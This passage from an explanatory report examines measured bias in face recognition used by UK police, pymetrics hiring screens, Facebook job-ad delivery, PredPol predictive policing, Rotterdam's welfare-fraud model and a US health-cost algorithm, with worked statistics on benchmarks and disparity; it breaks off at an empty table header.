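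At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. The seriousness of the loss depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of true matches. If police images behaved the same way, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. But blurred images usually score lower against the right person than posed photographs do, so the higher threshold may also have removed many true matches. Finding out would require a count of which leads proved correct.

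The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but gave more weight to the harm it did to investigations. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The Home Office argues that trained officers check every result and look for other evidence before acting. An official inspection was due to examine this safeguard.

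The ICO, the data protection regulator, was not told about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot work out which row of the table is closest to police practice.

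### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, made by the company IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and a gallery of the same size. The highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores found every true match and returned no false ones, so the test had no errors to compare for disparity.

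Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of true matches for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, a statistically significant difference. The new algorithm's advantage is that police would have no reason to use either threshold if their images were as good as the volunteers'.

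A result of zero errors is also uncertain. If n independent searches produce no false result, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The test ran roughly 600 searches for Black women, so their true FPIR could be as high as about 0.5%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the searches involved only 60 women and so were not independent.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test says that the laboratory results will help determine the operating threshold and that officials will monitor the system in use. The Cognitec software was still running in December 2025. The Home Office planned to test the replacement in operation early in 2026 and expected it to enter service that year.

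Replacing old software can bring large gains. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec had updated its product several times since the 2020 version. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk in itself. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in NIST's search test on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, much closer in size to the police database. However, a high overall ranking does not establish that errors are equal across groups.

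### Why the errors differ

Training data is the usual explanation for unequal false match rates. If a network sees few Black women during training, it learns less about how their faces differ and may give two different women similar templates. The strongest evidence comes from the 2019 tests, in which several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the general pattern. Chinese developers presumably had more photographs of East Asian people. NIST adds that developers generally have not trained their algorithms to equalize false positive rates.

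Correcting the data is difficult because developers often collect millions of photographs from the internet without knowing who is in them. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that researchers do not know whether skin tone, facial structure or something else accounts for the gaps, so it is unclear which groups developers should balance in a dataset.

Poor photography explains missed matches better than it explains false matches. An underexposed photograph loses detail in dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height shows a very tall or short person at an angle. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes these problems from false matches, which occur mainly because two faces are alike and can occur even in perfect photographs. Better lighting would therefore help reduce missed matches but would not eliminate false matches.

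The gallery can produce a disparity even if the algorithm treats every pair of faces alike, because a group with more people in the gallery offers more chances of a false match. In the Cognitec test, three-quarters of the gallery photographs showed people aged 40 or younger, which may help to explain why the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 but 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76.

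### What a laboratory test leaves out

The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police may have only a grainy image of a half-hidden face. Critics have faulted NIST's tests for using images that are too good. NIST replies that large gaps in false positives appear even with good images, and that poor images may widen or narrow them depending on the algorithm. As an example of the danger of poor images, Grother cites a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high score against the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists thinks bias may be larger in uncontrolled conditions than in benchmarks, but it is harder to measure there.

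The tests of the British software also covered only the algorithm's output, not the officers who compare the faces. Depending on their skill, those officers might reject most false results or accept them.

The FPIR also depends on the size and make-up of the database. The real one is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, and most of the people police arrest are white. If its photographs followed the arrest figures, it would contain about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and 2.5 million of white women, 84 times as many. Under the formula for independent comparisons, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for white women, so the ratio between them would fall from about 100 to 6. These are rough estimates, because the rate for white women probably comes from a single false match and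 the software may not treat comparisons independently. To get the actual figures, a force would have to search its own database for people it knows are not in it.

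## Records from hiring software in use

Vendors of hiring software rarely let outsiders study their records of the applicants they score. An exception is pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. It gave independent researchers its records of about 4.2 million applications, submitted by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used the records to find out whom the software screened out, and how often it screened out the same person everywhere they applied. Their agreement gave pymetrics no veto over the findings.

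### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already held the job at that company from a random selection of other people in the pymetrics database. An employer could choose its best staff as the examples, but the comparison group was not people who had done the job badly. The model therefore learned to predict whether someone plays like the chosen employees.

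The software scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends anyone above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count the other 42% as rejected, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

The games contain no names, schools or hobbies, so a name-swapping audit would have nothing to change. pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every model. External researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that training had constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

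### Why pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. But each employer hires only for its own positions, and a pooled ratio can look fine when some of them have large disparities. Here is an invented example with two positions:

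| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 70 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Second position | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 109 of 200 | 0.91 |

The first position fails the rule, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 3.0). The second position slightly favours Black applicants, so the pooled ratio passes, but that does not help a Black applicant who applied only for the first. If 50 people from each group had been recommended for the second position, the pooled ratio would still pass, at 0.83.

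US guidelines apply the test job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues did the same. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, and 82 positions (10.6%) remained after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for these. The same procedure found adverse impact against white applicants in only 4 of 877 positions, so chance is unlikely to explain the 82.

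Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. That is higher than their share of all positions, partly because a gap is easier to detect when many people apply. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications, or about 29 in every 100, would have gone forward.

Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their applications. The rate also varied by occupation. Black applicants faced adverse impact in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1% of sales positions. Combining positions by occupation again hid nearly all of the adverse impact.

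Differences between men and women were much smaller. The software recommended 55.7% of men and 55.1% of women, and in the position-by-position test, 17 positions (1.75%) had adverse impact against women and one had adverse impact against men. But Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against them, which the results for women as a whole do not show. The figure for Black men was 35%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because dividing people by both race and sex creates more groups, and the highest selection rate among the groups tends to rise as their number grows.

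An auditor who pools data from a vendor's clients can miss disparities that US guidelines would treat as a reason to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance on New York's audit law appears to allow this.

### Rejection by every employer

More than half a million people in the records applied for several positions. Of those who applied for four, 10% received no recommendation at all, and of those who applied for ten, 4% received none. To judge whether this systemic rejection is unusually common, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if the decisions were independent. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the probability of rejection from all k positions is

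(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If every position rejected 42% of applicants and rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied for ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate and found more systemic rejection than independence would predict, however many applications people had made. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% who were rejected from all ten amount to about 21 people.

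One reason for the overlap is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. A bad session can therefore count against someone at several companies for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models used by more than one employer, although very few people applied to two employers that used the same model.

Bommasani and colleagues then made the same calculation for the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US companies. If employers' decisions were independent, 57.7% of applicants with two applications would be expected to hear from neither employer, and the actual figure was 58.2%. For four applications, the expected figure was 33.3% and the actual figure was 28.9%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences could be explained by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest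 that the extra systemic rejection in the pymetrics records may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who shared no software would still tend to reject the same weak applicants, so their decisions would not be independent either. To separate the vendor's effect from this ordinary agreement, researchers would need records of the same real applicants screened by different vendors.

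Applying more widely would reduce an applicant's risk of systemic rejection. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. They also simulated applications to positions that attracted overlapping groups of applicants. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. However, 84% of the people in the records applied only once, and a recommendation only moved them on to a recruiter.

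### What the pymetrics records leave out

Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race. The ratios could also be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race perform differently from those who didn't.

The records also show only whom the software recommended, not whom employers hired. Some clients divided recommended applicants into further tiers, and an employer could have narrowed or widened the gap at the interview stage. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether the people the software recommended would have done the job better than those it rejected. Without that information, the records for the 82 positions show a disparity that an employer would have to justify, but they don't show that the employer broke the law.

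### Who sees the job advertisement

The pymetrics records include only applicants, and software may already have influenced who applied. On a platform such as Facebook, an employer chooses the audience for an advertisement, but the platform decides which members of that audience see it. Each time the platform has space to show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction whose result can depend on both the advertisers' bids and how relevant the platform expects each advertisement to be to that person.

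Suppose an employer offers $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 6% of men and 4% of women will click. Showing the advertisement to a man is then worth 6 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 4 cents. If rival advertisements are worth 5 cents whoever sees them, the job advertisement wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Real auctions are more complicated, but a small difference in predicted interest can have a large effect, just as a small difference in scores can at a threshold.

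In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested how Facebook delivers advertisements by buying some with identical target audiences. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs an audience that was 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies an audience that was 75% Black. The same advertisement reached an audience that was more than 55% male on a very low budget but less than 45% male on a high one, because other advertisers were competing harder for women's attention.

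Ali and colleagues tested whether users' reactions caused the skew in delivery by making stereotypically male and female images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the two kinds of image differently. Since no user could tell them apart, an automated system must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

The disparity in who sees ads for lumber jobs might reflect who is qualified for them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) extended the method to control for qualifications. It found that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by gender beyond what qualifications could justify, but found no such skew on LinkedIn. The difference suggests that advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce this kind of skew.

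Equality bodies in two countries have since ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner. Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral words and images. KVIA reports that Facebook showed mechanic jobs mainly to men and preschool teaching jobs mainly to women, and that Global Witness found similar patterns in six countries. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and said the company must revise it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes this as a finding of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

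France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. NDTV reported that Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. A year later, in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants still cited the institute's ruling as having established the discrimination.

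### Algorithms that widened selection

Other studies have found that an algorithm chose a broader range of people than recruiters did. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a randomised trial at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained a model on past applications to predict whether an applicant would receive a job offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random draw then gave each of the 800 an even chance of an automatic interview, and recruiters screened the others as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

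Recruiters alone interviewed about half of the candidates the model rated highly. Automatically offering them interviews raised the share to about 80%, and most of the rest had withdrawn. The recruiters would therefore have rejected the extra 30%, of whom 37% passed their interviews. Those who joined the company also wrote more code than other recruits. Cowgill reports that the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. However, the 2020 draft has no breakdown by sex or race, so it is unclear how much women and minorities gained.

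It may seem odd that a model trained on recruiters' decisions could be less biased than the recruiters. Cowgill's explanation is that recruiters are inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter sees 100 pairs of applicants and interviews one from each pair. One applicant in each pair went to an obscure college and has a 40% chance of passing, and the other went to a famous college and has a 20% chance. The recruiter prefers famous colleges but doesn't always follow that preference. The company records only who received an offer:

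| Obscure-college applicants interviewed | Offers, obscure college | Offers, famous college | College the model prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 16 | 12 | Obscure |
| 20 of 100 | 8 | 16 | Famous |

In the first row, the recruiter interviewed enough obscure-college applicants for their better results to show. In the second, the model copies the recruiter's prejudice. The break-even point is one interview in three. But if the interviewers are also prejudiced and pass only 15% of the obscure-college applicants, the model favors the famous college even when the recruiter chooses between the two colleges at random. Cowgill's method therefore depends on reasonably fair interviews, just as the warehouse company's model depended on fair managers.

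Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, looked at a way of giving unfamiliar applicants a chance deliberately. They used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. They trained an ordinary model on the 2016 and 2017 applications to predict who would be hired if interviewed, and compared it with an exploring model that ranked applicants by

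score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger for people whose backgrounds are unlike those in the training data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the exploring model chooses the one it knows less about, because the result will teach it more. Li and colleagues simulated both models' choices among later applicants, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had given:

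| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired after interview | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose people who were much more likely to be hired, but they had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The company never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from similar applicants whom it did interview. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had been selecting on qualities missing from the data, but the researchers found no sign of this.

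The exploring model also treated groups unequally. It selected Asian applicants at only about 0.4 times the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, which would fail the four-fifths rule. This imbalance might not last, because the bonus shrinks as the model learns more about each kind of applicant. Once the bonus has shrunk, a group's share depends mainly on how often the company hires applicants from that group after interviewing them.

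Software can also change who applies. In a field experiment, Mallory Avery and colleagues found that the gap between women's and men's completion rates for job applications narrowed when AI assessed the applications. Their survey evidence suggests that some women expected human evaluators to be biased.

### Why the results differ

Bommasani and colleagues compared groups screened by the same software, while Cowgill compared software with recruiters, as did Li and colleagues. A model can improve on recruiters and still fail the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8. At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants at only about 0.6 times the rate for white applicants, so a model that raised the ratio to 0.7 would have narrowed the gap but still failed. The pymetrics records do not show what recruiters would have done with the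 same applicants, so the software might have been better or worse than the process it replaced.

The training data also differed. pymetrics used current employees as its examples of success, which excluded anyone the employer had wrongly rejected. The models in the other two studies learned from the results of interviews, which could reveal that recruiters had underrated some applicants. But learning from interviews does not guarantee wider selection, since the ordinary model of Li and colleagues did so and still cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half. The same model raised women's share from 34% to 41%, so an employer that checked its results only by sex would have concluded that it widened selection.

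## Records from policing, welfare and health scores in use

Police forces, welfare offices and hospitals also use scores. People don't apply for police patrols or fraud inspections, so researchers have to decide what share of these an unbiased system would have given a group before they can call the group's actual share too large. This question rarely comes up in hiring, where employers choose among people who applied and a group's selection rate is easy to define.

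### Scores for places

Some police software scores places and some scores people. Forces use place scores to decide where to send officers during a shift, which affects everyone who lives in the area or passes through it. They use person scores to put named individuals on a list.

PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, uses the type, location and time of past crimes to pick squares of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, for officers to patrol. It does not use race as an input. In 2021 the news organisations The Markup and Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million of its predictions, which they had found on an unsecured server and which covered 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. More than one in 33 US residents lived where the software could have influenced patrols, according to Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to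 Be Free of Biases*.

The Markup (2021) ranked census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, by how many predictions each received. The most-targeted 5% of block groups had a larger Black or Latino share than the jurisdiction as a whole in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, and a larger white share in eight. In Salisbury, Maryland, the median block group was about 26% Black, while the most-targeted ones were about 51% Black.

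The pattern was common but fairly weak in a typical jurisdiction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between a block group's predictions and the Black share of its population was 0.16. The correlation was −0.26 for the white share and 0.27 for the share of households earning less than $45,000, so predictions followed low income at least as closely as race. These figures may be too low, because a prediction covers about one block and a block group contains 28 on average. The Markup also compared blocks within 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, predictions fell most often on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents.

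The software only recommends where to patrol, and few departments would release records of how officers responded to its predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests in the predicted areas were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. The leaked data therefore show a disparity in where the software recommended patrols, but they do not show that it changed how police treated anyone. The deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, described the software to Sankin and colleagues as "policing bias-by-proxy", and the department has stopped using it.

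### The benchmark problem

Suppose that 30% of the people living in the squares a program picks are Black. Whether that is too many depends on the benchmark, the share that someone would expect without bias. These figures are invented:

| Benchmark | Black share | Share in the squares ÷ benchmark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 20% | 1.50 | Assumes that crime is spread evenly |
| Victims in reported crimes | 30% | 1.00 | Depends on who calls the police |
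| People arrested | 40% | 0.75 | Depends on where police look and whom they arrest |
| People stopped | 50% | 0.60 | Depends on whom officers find suspicious |

Black residents are exposed to one and a half times as many patrols as their share of the population would predict, but little more than half as many as their share of past stops would predict. Critics who wanted to accuse the program of racial profiling would therefore use population as the benchmark, while its defenders would use stops or arrests. Stops and arrests are the worst benchmarks for judging a police force, because a force that had always stopped too many Black people would pass.

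The Markup found that the areas the software targeted had more Black and Latino residents than the surrounding jurisdictions, but for 29 of the agencies, the targeting matched existing patterns in FBI arrest statistics. Black people had the highest arrest rate per head in 90% of the jurisdictions. The Markup concluded that the software at best reproduced what officers were already doing, and at worst would reinforce it.

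The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objected to treating a larger number of predictions in poor and Black neighbourhoods as evidence of bias, arguing that residents may need extra patrols if their neighbourhoods have more burglaries. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the company's software would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to shrink the gap, with some loss of accuracy. PredPol kept the original version. Its chief executive gave a reason similar to Singal's, saying that the alternative would give less protection to the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

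Neither side can settle this with police records alone. For drug offences, health surveys that ask people about their drug use provide an outside benchmark. In Lum and Isaac's simulation for Oakland, estimated drug use was about even across races, but the software would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Different rates of drug use cannot explain that gap. For burglary, both sides have a weaker case. Victims rather than officers make most of the reports, but nobody knows how many victims in each neighbourhood don't report.

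### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

An experiment can avoid the choice of benchmark by comparing arrests with and without the software. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, an algorithm and a crime analyst each drew up a map of 20 squares, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing its source. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

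The Black, Latino and white shares of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division were also about the same. Inside the squares, arrests and reported crime both roughly doubled on algorithm days. The ratio of arrests to crimes did not change significantly in two divisions, and in the third it fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

This is good evidence that switching from an analyst to the algorithm did not greatly change the racial mix of arrests across a division, but much weaker evidence about arrests inside the squares. In the Southwest division, which had the most arrests inside the squares, Black people accounted for 71 of 102 of them on analyst days (70%) and 158 of 208 on algorithm days (76%). With samples this small, a gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is the usual standard.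 There were many more arrests division-wide, but under 8% of them happened inside the squares, so a change in the racial mix there would hardly have changed the division-wide mix.

The trial also had no days without any targeting. If the analysts' maps already sent too many officers to Black neighbourhoods and the algorithm did the same, the trial would have shown no difference. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, although they thought it unlikely that these had risen while arrests stayed level. The design also could not reveal a slow feedback loop. The two kinds of day alternated at random in the same streets, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both maps.

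The algorithm in the trial learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Brantingham and colleagues warned that the trial's result might not hold for drug offences or arrests, so it does not contradict Lum and Isaac's simulation.

### How often the predictions were right

Unequal patrols are easier to justify if they prevent crime. At an average level of patrol in the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that more rigorous tests have found smaller benefits. A randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

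Journalists later checked 23,631 of the predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The check had to leave out places that officers had patrolled, because a patrol can prevent a crime, which makes a good prediction look wrong, or discover one that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

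The software could have been useful despite a low success rate, because serious crime is rare on any one block during any one shift. If a random square had a 0.1% chance of such a crime, a success rate of 0.4% would be four times better than chance. Officers would still be sent to 249 squares without a reported crime for every square with one. People in those 249 squares would face extra suspicion, so the racial disparity matters more when accuracy is low.

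### Scores for people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of involvement in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. According to The Markup, the Chicago Sun-Times obtained the list in 2017 and reported that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence.

Black men are a small minority of Chicago's population, so 85% is a huge disparity relative to population. But judging whether the list was biased requires knowing how many people in each group later shot someone or were shot. Even that comparison is hard to interpret because it combines victims and perpetrators. A high score might be a reason to offer someone help or a reason to watch him, and a false positive does much more harm in the second case.

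In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used such scores as a reason to watch people. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the office's system had picked as likely to commit crimes. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that at least one in ten people on the list were minors, many with only one or two previous arrests.

Both kinds of software are common in Britain. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had tried to predict crime with such systems. Its announcement of the report puts the number at 33 or more, including the Metropolitan Police and the forces for Manchester and the West Midlands. Amnesty argues that the systems learn from discriminatory police data and amount to racial profiling. The count shows how widely forces have used the software, but measuring its effect on the people they stop or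 arrest would require a comparison like the one in Los Angeles, preferably with some areas or days without any targeting.

### Welfare inspections in Rotterdam

Researchers studying PredPol had its predictions but little information about what happened next. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the model itself, which the city used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model, which the consulting firm Accenture helped to build, gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Investigators checked bank statements in some cases and visited homes in others, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

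The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting the model, its code and its training data. The city agreed to release the model and code, and accidentally disclosed some of the data. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they tested the model.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationship history and about 20 measures of language. Of these, 54 recorded caseworkers' opinions, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished account of the investigation by Lighthouse and WIRED. For the general comments field, the model received a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not, so praise for a recipient's motivation had the same effect on the score as a complaint about it.

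Braun and colleagues compared groups in two ways. They compared the scores of real men and women, for example, and then made two copies of everyone's record, one marked male and the other female, and scored both. The copies work like a name-swapping audit, except that this was the actual model and the change could be made to any input. These were the main results:

| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the group named first |
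|---|---|
| Women and men, with only sex changed | 1.25 times |
| Poor and good Dutch, with only the language inputs changed | 2.2 times |
| People with and without financial difficulties, as they are | More than 2 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men, with several inputs changed | More than 5 times |

The two methods can give different answers. Braun and colleagues found that women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's when they compared people as they are, but almost 0.02 higher when they changed only the sex in each record. Women must therefore have had other characteristics that lowered their scores, perhaps better Dutch. In artificial data designed to resemble the real records, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged even though being a woman still raised the score, so an auditor who looked only at flag rates would have missed that effect. The gap between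 parents and others was large, but setting everyone's record to one child raised the number flagged at the usual threshold by only about 9%, so most of the gap came from inputs that go along with having children.

Small effects also add up. The Pulitzer Center account starts with a typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means greater suspicion and the city might investigate anyone above 27,000. Changing the person's sex to female adds 4,542 places, having two children adds 2,134, a recently ended long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The resulting profile, a struggling single mother, ranks 28,717th, though none of the changes alone would have crossed the threshold.

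The training data explain part of this. They covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some at random, some after anonymous tips and some because they belonged to a category under review that year. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample of that size would have included about 880, yet youth raised scores more than any other characteristic. Honest mistakes on forms were also labelled as fraud. People who read Dutch poorly may well make more such mistakes, so the model could learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

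The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that means 50% more violations per investigation, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. But Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy curve for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing".

Braun and colleagues could not establish whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city refused to release investigation results by group. Those results would be a poor benchmark anyway, since the city investigated many people because it already suspected them. The random sample would be much better, as the city could use it to compare false positive rates between groups without relying on anyone's suspicions.

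Even without those figures, the use of language is open to objection, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high risk by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and later acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. According to the Pulitzer Center's companion story, outside auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

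Few agencies have been as open as Rotterdam. Amnesty International studied the fraud-control algorithms of Denmark's welfare agency from May 2022 to April 2024, starting with a year of desk research. In an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty says it asked the contractor NNIT about its agreement with the Danish authorities, but NNIT cited confidentiality and gave no further information. Documents can show which inputs an agency uses, but outsiders can't test how changing one input affects the score without access to the model.

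### A health score that predicted cost

In police and welfare records, the best measure of who deserved attention usually comes from the agency being examined for bias. Hospitals have diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which give researchers a benchmark separate from the score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used these data in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to test a commercial program that picked patients for extra care, including specially trained nurses and additional appointments. Health systems applied programs of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

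The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

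The program did not use race. It was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The program was therefore close to fair by the calibration test that defenders of COMPAS relied on. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so any program that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including transport, work commitments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

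To measure the effect on admission to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping a white patient just above the 97th percentile for a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated the swaps until patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is an upper estimate of what a better program could do. The swaps use illnesses recorded in the same year, which a program would have to predict in advance, and they only ever replace white patients with Black ones. A second experiment is a better guide. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, without race, and changed only the label. These are the results for the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

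| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
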